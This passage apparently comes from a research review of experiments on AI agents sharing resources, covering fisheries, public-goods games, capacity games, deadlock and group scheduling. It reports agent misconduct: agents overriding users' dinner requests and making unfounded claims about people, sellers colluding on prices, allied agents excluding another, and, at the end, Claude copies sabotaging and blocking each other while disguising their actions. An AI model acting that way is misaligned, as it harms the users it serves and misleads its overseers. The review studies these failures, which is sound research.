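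Opus 5 agents often had the facts but didn't act on them. For 80% of the scattered patients they failed, at least one agent had all the relevant information by the end of the morning. Their most common mistake was to offer a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often sent urgent patients away with a place on the waiting list, self-care advice or a suggestion to try the emergency department.

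Messaging didn't help much here either. Silent teams did at least as well as communicating ones for every model except GPT-5.6-terra, and silent Opus 5 teams did 11.5 points better. Silent agents could still read each other's notes on patients' records, which may have been enough to coordinate.

With clearer instructions, the teams of separate agents outscored the coordinators. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to pass urgent patients off to an alternative, to act on facts they heard from other callers, and to book before ending a call. Over all 24 scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. The coordinators reached 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5, but they didn't have these instructions, so the results don't show that separate agents are better. The original comparison favored the coordinators, because the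 researchers had screened the scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%.

### Messages that arrive too late

In one of the personal-assistant scenarios, four colleagues share a dinner order with a $92 limit. Darius has coeliac disease, so he can't eat gluten. He has asked that nobody spend the budget on expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes will do. An order that respects this costs $91.90.

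Over all 25 scenarios with Opus 5, coordinators honoured the request 88% of the time and communicating teams did so 44% of the time. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Success depends on one user's request, so the score is weak evidence of how well the order suited everyone else.

Much of the trouble came from timing, because an agent receives a message only when its next turn begins, and it may have placed the order by then. Across the four models tested, the request had been sent to the ordering agent in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but the agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Orders met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had received it before ordering, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not.

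Agents also overrode each other. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order against the requesting user's wishes. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person, according to the judge model, Opus 5.

To test fixes, Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes that had failed. With nothing changed, the reruns succeeded 45.5% of the time for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5, so any fix had to beat those rates. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages raised success to 73.1% for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5.

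Written house rules also helped, but less reliably. In new runs, they raised success to 58% for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5, well below the coordinators. One rule required agents to ask a person's agent before changing that person's food, but over 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent. The checkout block worked without relying on agents to remember a rule.

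### Different goals or divided information?

An agent that serves one user has different goals and different information from a coordinator. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) largely removed the difference in goals. It contains 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries, and in each task two agents add one feature each to the same code. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing code that contains them all, but in 77% of tasks their separate solutions for the individual features conflict when merged.

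Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but it can message the other agent at any time. The researchers then merge the copies and run the tests for both features, so the agents succeed or fail together. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. So dividing work between agents can make success much less likely even when their interests don't conflict.

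Messages reduced clashes between the two copies but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one failed task, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Agents can't see each other's copies, so they can't check such promises before relying on them. The other 26% were failures to communicate, such as an unanswered question.

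The researchers also tried larger groups on 46 of the tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent also brought a new feature, some of this fall is expected, because more features have to work. If each feature independently worked 83% of the time, two would both work 69% of the time and four would all work 47% of the time, which is still well above the observed 30%.

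These models are more than a year old. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them newer, on tasks that divide information within a team. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything, an executor edits the files but sees only a summary of the requirements, and a verifier approves or rejects the result. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 37.8% of tasks as a team and 35.6% as a single agent with full access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher as a team, while some other models scored a few points lower.

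Some information was still lost between agents. The planner's messages contained 79% of the critical details on average, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and results (it may have used others without repeating them). In a separate test with one model, teams did better than a single agent on tasks where it struggled, but worse on tasks where it already did well. Dividing information therefore hurts performance, but a planner's help can outweigh that harm when a single agent would struggle.

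Divided information is therefore a better-supported explanation than different goals. It can cause large losses even among agents with compatible tasks, and it accounts for most of the clinic gap in three of five models. Making agents read their messages also fixed many failed orders without changing anyone's goals. In the token-budget example, Omar and Rosa had already offered to give way, so the agents only had to learn this and act on it.

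Neither explanation fits Opus 5's clinic teams very well. A third possibility is that dividing authority among the agents caused the difficulty. A coordinator manages all the routine appointments itself, but an agent in a team often has to take a slot that another agent manages. Opus 5 may have been reluctant to do that, just as it never stopped other users' jobs on the cluster. But it changed other people's dinner orders freely, so this reluctance can't be a general trait of the model.

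The remedy is also in dispute. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the CooperBench researchers think agents need training in cooperation, not just better prompts. In one exchange it quotes, an agent warns its partner that a planned change will cause a conflict, and the partner goes ahead anyway. But a few paragraphs of instructions were enough to put the clinic teams ahead of an uninstructed coordinator. The instructions may have worked because Paliskara and colleagues had already studied how those agents failed. People who connect their agents to strangers' agents usually won't have that knowledge.

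### Honest users and a trusted coordinator

The simulated users in *Worse Together* were unusually considerate. Rosa, for example, volunteers that her work can wait until Friday. If a real cluster gave tokens to whoever had the most urgent need, Rosa would have a reason to call her work urgent, and a lead that ranked jobs by value would reward her for it. The experiments mostly leave out this problem, which is Fearon's problem of private information, so different goals could do much more harm in practice than they did in these experiments.

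Episodes were also short. The longest covered one simulated night, and the group orders had a window of 21 minutes. Agents had no later encounters where they could repay favours or punish others for grabbing resources, so the experiments couldn't test whether repetition would make them cooperate. With repeated encounters, agents might also have settled on a routine for sharing or started retaliating over cancelled jobs.

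The coordinator sees every request, an advantage that many real groups couldn't give it. For the team dinner, it also reads everyone's notes about their health. Colleagues might accept that, but competing companies probably wouldn't give one agent their plans and budgets. For them, the coordinator's score is mainly an estimate of how much worse separate agents perform. A shared order of priority or a rule about unread messages would require them to reveal much less.

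Few other groups are likely to repeat the work soon, because running the 74 MAMUBench scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents that communicate takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

### Predicting the best arrangement for a shared goal

Forecasting looks more promising when all the agents work toward one goal. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared five arrangements: a single agent, agents working independently, agents under an orchestrator, agents debating as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 combinations of arrangement, language model and benchmark, and gave each arrangement the same total computing budget.

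The effect of using a team varied widely. Teams with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where different agents can study company filings and news at the same time. Independent agents scored 70% lower than a single agent on a planning test based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. Teams treated looking up the recipe and checking the inventory as separate jobs, and used much of their budget on messages. Teams and single agents did about equally well on average across all the benchmarks.

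Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results. Its inputs included the language model's general ability, the number of tools in the task, how well a single agent did and how much coordination each arrangement required. For combinations left out of the fitting, the statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone and 20% for random guessing.

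The 87% figure is for choosing among arrangements, which is easier than predicting how well any of them will do. The statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates, and it did worse on benchmarks it hadn't seen. The 87% comes from combinations within the same six benchmarks. Every kind of team did badly at the Minecraft test, so someone who had seen those results could also guess that the next language model should work alone on it.

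A shared goal makes the forecaster's task easier in other ways. People can agree on which arrangement is best because they judge it by one score. Users with separate goals may disagree. On the shared cluster, the plan with the highest total value may leave Omar with nothing, and he might prefer a plan with a lower total that runs some of his jobs. The owner of a team can also act on the forecast by switching to a better arrangement, while separate users would all have to agree to switch. Kim and colleagues list interaction among several users among the settings their benchmarks may not represent.

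Their best-supported finding was that adding agents helps less once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a task set. In the token-budget scenarios, Sonnet 5's coordinator achieved only 32% of the best possible value, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the communicating team achieved 12%. Success rate and share of the best possible value are different measures, so this isn't a direct test of the finding, but it is a reason to doubt that rules for dividing one owner's work will carry over to agents whose users are competing for the same budget.

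## Experiments on scarce resources, agent diversity and learning

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents by trial and error in a simple apple-collecting game. Each agent could also fire a beam that briefly removed the other from play. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly, and learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. By 2024, researchers were putting language models into similar games. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents an orchard that they could strip bare. The agents were inclined to cooperate but didn't seem to understand how. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource that regrows. Most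 of the models tested exhausted it.

### A lake that can run out

In GovSim's fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The *sustainable catch* is the most the group can take without starting the next month with fewer fish. If the stock is *h* and the group takes *x*, this requires 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, so *x* can be at most half of *h*. For a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the first catch of 60 leaves 40, which grow to 80. A second catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents take all of these in the third month.

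Each agent gets 20 tons if the group empties the lake at once, but 120 tons over the year if the group keeps to the sustainable catch. So even a selfish agent has good reason to hold back, as long as it expects the others to do the same.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three versions of the simulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, and most models never did. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. In another test, groups of four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a newcomer joined, instructed to care only about its own profit. The share of runs in which the resource lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, although in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

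### Newer models in a shrinking lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of the fishery. Each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. A full lake yields 50 units a round, enough for seven agents. In the scarcest version, the lake shrinks until it yields 28, enough for only four of the five (a capacity ratio of 0.8).

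In some runs, agents could also propose laws, written as short programs. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and any law they passed took effect automatically. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled a member. Each condition had 40 runs.

| Condition | Full lake | Lake that shrinks to feed four of five |
|---|---|---|
| No laws | 52.5% | 0% |
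| Agents write laws | 75.0% | 2.5% |
| Laws plus extended reasoning | Not tested | 27.5% |
| Laws plus a reserve of 100 units | Not tested | 27.5% |

The improvement in the full lake was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the study's six comparisons. In the shrinking lake, laws alone made almost no difference.

Extended reasoning and a reserve raised success equally, but in different ways. The five agents need 35 units a round, so a yield of 28 leaves them 7 short each round, or 84 over 12 rounds. A reserve of 100 covers this shortfall if the agents pass a law to share it out. Ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five members, while all eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had expelled someone. Agents with extended reasoning overfished less, but on average fewer than one of the five was still active at the end of a run.

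The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. Across the runs without extended reasoning or a reserve, about one proposal in six would have expelled a member named on the ballot, and only 1.6% of these passed. In a controlled test, agents approved a law 8% of the time when the ballot named the member it would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would come in a later round. So whether a group adapted to scarcity depended partly on how the software worded the ballot.

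### Do reasoning models take more?

Experiments with earlier models suggested that they do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a contribution game, a larger version of the common-pot game described earlier. Each agent got 20 tokens a round. The pot grew by 60% and all seven agents shared it, so a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token it put in. Agents could also choose to join a group whose members could reward or fine one another.

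| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Four models without extended reasoning | 13.7 to 18.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The reasoning models gave less, but contributions didn't consistently fall as reasoning increased. As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased, so did its average contribution, even though low contributions were most common at high effort.

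*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested groups that mixed the reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o. Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. But the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned overall. If every owner picked the higher-earning model, they would therefore all earn less than if they had all picked GPT-4o, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

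By 2026 the contrast had largely disappeared in single-round games. Of the models Tewolde and colleagues tested, only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. They speculate that developers now train all their models, even those that don't reason at length when used, on written reasoning. If so, the earlier experiments may have measured a difference in training as much as the effect of reasoning.

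In Rehm's fishery, reasoning had the opposite effect, probably because greed has different consequences in the two kinds of game. In a contribution game, an agent always earns more in a given round by keeping its tokens, whereas an agent that overfishes loses part of its own future catch, which reasoning can help it see.

Tewolde and colleagues also measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation different arrangements achieved. On their scale, 0% means that everyone acts selfishly and 100% that everyone cooperates.

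| Arrangement | All models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Reputation worked worst. Fuller records seemed to make it less effective, contrary to theory, perhaps because these models handled long records badly. The agents even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

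### Seven small models and one shared resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) varied how many of seven agents a resource could serve at once, from one to six, which none of these dilemmas did. The paper's examples include medical devices sharing a wireless channel and electric cars sharing chargers. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are.

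The agents use six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters (one model appears twice). Each model reads a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds and assigns probabilities to the next number. Outside code adds up the probabilities of every number that would fit within the capacity. Call the total *q*. An agent then tries with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

where *p* is its disposition. If *q* is 0.8, an agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast and tries 80% of the time, while one with *p* = 0 does the opposite and tries 20% of the time. An agent with *p* = 0.5 tries half the time whatever its model predicts.

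The game is a version of the El Farol problem. If demand fits the capacity, agents that tried for the resource gain a point and the others lose one. If demand exceeds capacity, the payoffs are reversed.

Johnson switched on three features in turn: different models, learning and group formation. Learning agents adjust *p*. Agents that can form groups join others with similar dispositions and change groups if their loyalty falls too low.

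| Level | Models | Learning | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2, and ran the others for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds at each capacity. With room for one to three agents, level 1 overloaded least often and level 2 most often, while levels 4 and 5 also overloaded often. With room for four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload rate fell almost to zero as capacity grew. The curves crossed near a capacity ratio of 0.5.

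Group formation had opposite effects on the two sides of the crossover. In a test with 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when six agents could use the resource and raised it by 8.9 points when ten could.

Johnson concludes that designers can choose the right kind of agent from the capacity ratio alone. A city with seven electric cars and two chargers should give the cars identical, cheap software. With five chargers, it should give them different models that learn.

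### Why group sizes matter

The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Agents in a group tend to act alike, which makes demand swing more widely. If all *n* members of a group always make the same choice, the group contributes *n*² times as much variance as a single agent. Groups of three, three and one therefore contribute 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 times as much, compared with 7² = 49 for a herd of seven and 7 for seven independent agents. Johnson argues that under scarcity, splitting into groups prevents the largest swings.

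The split may also explain why the crossover is near one half. If one group of three tries whenever the other holds back, demand is three or four in every round, depending on the seventh agent, so four places are always enough and two are always too few. If the agents instead formed three equal groups that took turns, about a third would try at once, and the crossover would be closer to 0.33.

Smaller swings in demand don't always mean fewer overloads, however. Suppose seven agents compete for two places, so that three or more attempts cause an overload. If the whole herd follows one fair coin toss, it overloads the places half the time, but if each agent tosses its own coin, overloads happen 77% of the time. Wide swings leave some rounds without an overload when average demand is above capacity, but cause overloads that wouldn't otherwise happen when it is below capacity.

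### Coins produce the same crossover

The simplest population to compare with Johnson's consists of seven independent devices that each try with probability *C*/7, where *C* is the capacity. With two places, each tries with probability 2/7. The chance that more than two try is

1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ − 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.095 − 0.266 − 0.319 = 0.32.

So even well-calibrated devices overload the two available places in about 32% of rounds. Johnson calculated level 1 the same way. The table compares these matched devices with seven agents that each toss a fair coin, and with groups of three, three and one in which each group shares a single fair coin toss.

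| Capacity | Matched devices overload | Seven fair coins overload | Three group coins overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 25% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 13% |

Fair coins do worse than matched devices up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards, which is where Johnson's curves cross. Grouping also reduces overload when capacity is very low and increases it when capacity is high. Fair coins produce this pattern without intelligence, learning or differences between models, as long as average demand stays near half the population whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that this happened at level 5, where average demand stayed around three or four agents even when more could have used the resource.

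The capacity ratio therefore predicts a lot about a population whose demand doesn't adjust to capacity, but less about agents that can find out how much capacity there is. When capacity is high, overload is near zero, but agents that keep demand between three and four leave some of the five places unused.

At a capacity of one, level 5 overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Johnson presents this as large individual profit alongside collective failure, but most of the wins came from holding back, which the scoring rule counts as a win during an overload. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so holding back accounted for at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points. An agent that never tried to use the resource would have won roughly 91.5% of the time.

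The formula for trying explains why the agents that oppose the forecast kept the system overloaded. After many crowded rounds, the models give a quiet round a low probability, so agents that follow the forecast mostly hold back, while those that oppose it mostly try. Two agents trying are enough to overload a single place. Johnson gave the agents these opposing dispositions at the start, so the conflict didn't arise only from differences between the language models.

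Three other choices limit what the experiment shows about AI agents in general.

- Level 1 is not a fair comparison for the others. Its access rate depends on both the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents don't know. If one of two chargers broke and seven cars kept trying with probability 2/7, they would overload the remaining charger 64% of the time.
- Level 4 differs from level 3 in more than learning. At level 3 all agents follow their forecasts, while at level 4 they start with dispositions spread evenly from follower to contrarian.
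- Johnson programmed the grouping rule. The experiment shows what groups do to demand, but leaves open whether real devices would form them.

The models are also tiny and old. Two of the seven agents use GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Johnson answers that small models are the relevant ones, because a device without a reliable connection has to run its model locally. That defence is reasonable for a medical pump but much weaker for agents that share a cloud budget.

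### Larger commercial models

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested commercial models in a related game. These agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and many had a personality written into their instructions. With four agents and two places, a group of larger models that included GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and four agents tossing fair coins would do so in 31.25%.

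Johnson cites this result as evidence that more capable models do worse. Mori and Johnson are more cautious, because the runs also differed in personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. They report no significance test for the difference. The capacity ratio was 0.5 in both cases, so the comparison can't show whether larger models would do better at a higher capacity ratio.

The personality tests are stronger evidence against relying on the ratio alone. Three agents, all using large models, competed for one place, so the ratio was always one third.

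| Instructions to all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Be cautious and avoid crowds | 25% |
| Do the opposite of what most people will do | 70% |
| Expect recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Expect that it won't be too crowded | 89% |

One or two sentences of instructions changed the overload rate by 64 percentage points. Knowing only the capacity and the number of agents would not distinguish these groups.

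The agents' goal, to win as many rounds as possible, also encouraged them to try too often. With three agents and one place, the expected number of winners is 3*p*(1 − *p*) if each tries with probability *p*. This is highest at *p* = 1/2, which causes overload half the time. Trying with probability 1/3 causes overload only 26% of the time but produces fewer winners. But the goal doesn't explain rates of 70% or more.

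Avoiding overload can also leave some agents with nothing. Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents by behaviour and found that about a quarter rarely tried to get the resource. These agents' longest stretches without it averaged 73.5 rounds. A monitoring system that counted only overloads would miss this failure.

### Deadlock

Sharing resources can also fail because each agent holds something that another needs. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the *dining philosophers*, a classic computing problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, they are in *deadlock*, and nobody can eat until somebody puts a fork down.

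When agents moved simultaneously and without communicating, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model. Agents choosing at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. With only 20 or 30 runs per model, the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play was not statistically significant.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 all deadlocked more often than the random agents but still served more meals per step. The deadlock rate, which measures how often a group gets stuck, matters most when getting stuck has serious consequences.

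Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Condition | Runs with deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five agents, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Instructions to sometimes wait before picking up a fork | 0% |
| Instructions that even-numbered agents start on the right and odd-numbered ones on the left | 0% |
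| Ten agents, no messages | 10% |

In one round of messages, the agents can announce their plans but can't respond to clashes. With three rounds, they can revise their plans, and they did what they had announced 76% of the time. The two successful instructions work without messages because they stop identical agents from all doing the same thing at once.

The result for ten agents is another reason to doubt that a single ratio is enough. Deadlock fell from 90% with five agents to 10% with ten, even though both groups had one fork per agent. This is partly because deadlock requires every fork to be taken while no agent has two, which is less likely with ten forks than with five. The random agents also deadlocked less often in the larger group.

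Taking turns solved the problem for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of runs because it chose to wait so often that groups ran out of time. Agents can therefore waste a shared resource by being too cautious as well as by grabbing it.

### When cooperation is costly

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents spend energy on every token they write and earn energy by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates energy to it. Three agents use models with about 4 billion parameters, and two use larger models with 8 and 9 billion. The energy used per token rises with the square root of model size, so the largest model spends 1.5 times as much per token as the smallest, and the larger models also write more tokens.

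The researchers told agents either to maximise their own energy or to maximise the group's total. Each version had five runs of 30 rounds.

| Agent | Active rounds, own energy | Active rounds, group's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| All five together | 109.2 | 112.2 |

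Agents pursuing their own energy never donated. With the shared goal, 29% of Gemma4-E4B's actions were donations, and nearly all the donations in the group went to the two larger agents. The larger agents survived longer, but Gemma4-E4B shut down in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one. The total number of active rounds hardly changed.

The donations probably worked against the agents' shared goal. The larger agents earned back less than half of the energy they spent, so keeping them running drained the group. When every agent worked for itself, the three small ones each earned more than they spent, but none did with the shared goal. The shared goal also changed which questions the agents attempted, so donations account for only part of this loss.

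With the shared goal, halving the number of questions helped two of the small agents, which earned about 1.3 units for every unit they spent, compared with about 0.9 when questions were plentiful. They spent less energy choosing a question and answered more of the hard ones correctly. Gemma4-E4B did worse and shut down in three of the five runs.

Discussion helped the agents avoid choosing the same question, but it used more energy than it saved. Without discussion, such clashes rose from 8.6 to 21.4 per run under the shared goal, but the agents stayed active for 143 rounds in total instead of 112. In DPBench, by contrast, extra rounds of messages eliminated deadlock without using any of the agents' resources.

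When the experiment added a low-energy way to sabotage a question, only one agent used it, four times in all. These small models rarely attacked one another, even when they could run out of energy.

### Alliances that exclude others

Agents can also cooperate at someone else's expense. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three sellers of an identical product that cost each of them 10. For ten rounds, the sellers set prices and could exchange messages. A run counted as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when sellers were also told to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they were given a patient, reward-seeking personality as well. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but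 the experiment does show that collusion can arise without any instruction to collude.

In another experiment, agents A, B and C each needed 10 hours on one graphics processor, split into a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue, but it could first move another agent to the front.

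When this was free, A and C tended to move each other forward. Their four stages took 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours, so B got nothing. In one log, A described its choice as "Creating an ally".

The alliance was unfair to B, but under the ordinary queue no agent would have finished the whole job. Completing all three first stages would have used 18 hours, leaving only two cheap hours. That was too little time for anyone's second stage, and no agent could have afforded the higher price. The alliance let two agents finish. B would still have done better in the ordinary queue, because each agent earned $500 for completing its first stage.

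An $80 charge for moving another agent forward weakened the alliance. A finished both stages but had no reason to pay to help C finish. Huang and colleagues report that the charge made monopolies less common. But it is hard to see how the charge helped B in this case, because B's first stage needed six hours and only four cheap hours remained.

The same study found that groups often conform. Majorities gradually won over a moderator that had initially opposed them, and agents dropped plans that met the required standards once another agent appeared to have authority. When agents share a resource, conformity would make them act alike, which widens swings in demand. However, the study tested conformity in group decisions, not in competition for capacity.

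### Which effects reverse under scarcity

The reversal is clearest for group formation. Johnson measured it in both directions with the same kinds of agents, and the coin calculations give the same pattern. Diversity and learning also go from harmful to helpful as capacity grows, but only compared with devices whose access rate someone has already matched to the capacity. Operators who can't set that rate can't choose such devices, so they can't decide from the capacity ratio alone whether to buy cheap, identical agents.

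Laws that the agents made themselves stopped helping when resources were scarce, but they did not become harmful. The effect of extended reasoning might reverse depending on scarcity, since reasoning helped agents in a shrinking lake but was associated with selfish choices in contribution games. However, no experiment here varied scarcity while switching reasoning on and off. Under the shared goal, agents made donations when there was a risk of shutdown. The donations stopped when the researchers removed the extra charge for large models and all five agents could support themselves.

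Whether communication helps seems to depend more on its timing and the resources it uses than on scarcity. Messages help if agents have time to revise their plans before acting, but can do harm if sending them uses up the resource the agents are trying to share. The token-budget agents described earlier also had this problem, because their jobs kept using up the budget while the agents negotiated.

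## Experiments on how outcomes vary between models, runs and starting points

Suppose a group of agents shares a server in one run of an experiment and competes for it in the next. A tiny difference at the start may have grown into a large one, an effect called sensitive dependence. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the two runs might have ended differently even from identical starts.

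To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to repeat runs from one start and compare them with runs from slightly different starts.

| Repeated runs from one start | Runs from slightly different starts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| End alike | End alike | Nothing to explain |
| End differently | End differently about as often | Chance during the run |
| End alike | End differently | Sensitive dependence |
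| End differently | End differently more often | Both |

If a group cooperates in 6 of 10 runs from each of two starting points, chance alone can explain the variation. The starting point matters if the group cooperates in all 10 runs from one and in none from another that is nearly identical.

A chance event early in a run may determine how the rest of it goes. To test for this path dependence, researchers can also save a run partway through and restart it several times from that point. If the restarts all end alike but fresh runs don't, something that happened before the saved point decided the outcome.

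Runs that start identically can still diverge, even at a *temperature* setting of zero, where a model always chooses the most likely next token instead of picking partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), identical runs of one coding agent typically diverged at the 56th token at this setting, and at the fifth token at the default setting. One cause is rounding, which can make the result of a long calculation depend on the order of its steps and on the hardware, according to *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026).

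### Committees that change their decisions

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy questions, each with three options, for 20 rounds before reaching a decision. They fixed the hardware and every setting, so exact reruns produced identical transcripts. They then gave the committees 20 versions of each of 12 questions: the original, ten rewordings and nine that changed only the formatting.

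The preferences of committees given different wording moved apart over the rounds, and their final decisions often differed. Nothing in these runs was random, so the wording must have caused the differences. Decisions often varied less when agents judged the same questions once, without discussion. So the rewording shifted some opinions immediately, and discussion tended to increase the shift.

Committees of commercial models gave different results even when researchers reran them from the same starting point at temperature zero. On a health question, the average distance between runs grew by about 2% a round for five copies of one model without assigned roles, fast enough to double every 31 rounds. For a mixture of models, it grew by about 10% a round, fast enough to double every 7. Letting agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the growth on all four questions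 tested, which suggests that reusing old arguments is one way small differences spread.

Many small changes don't affect the outcome, though. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, slightly altered a model's internal state while it was choosing a token. The alterations changed the text within the next ten tokens 11.8% of the time when the model's two best candidates were close, and never when one was far ahead. The researchers then followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording stayed different in all 15, but preferences or the decision changed in only four, including three where the decision changed. These 15 were picked because their text had already changed, so they don't show how often a random disturbance would alter a decision.

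The controlled tests in both studies relied mainly on one small model from 2024, and the committees had a shared task. The tests show that sensitive dependence can occur among language-model agents, but not how often it occurs among agents competing for resources.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model had directly conflicting instructions. Each had to convert the same Python program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

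With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, blocked each other's access and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic distinguished four outcomes: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one withdrew, all agreed on a truce, or they reached no settlement.

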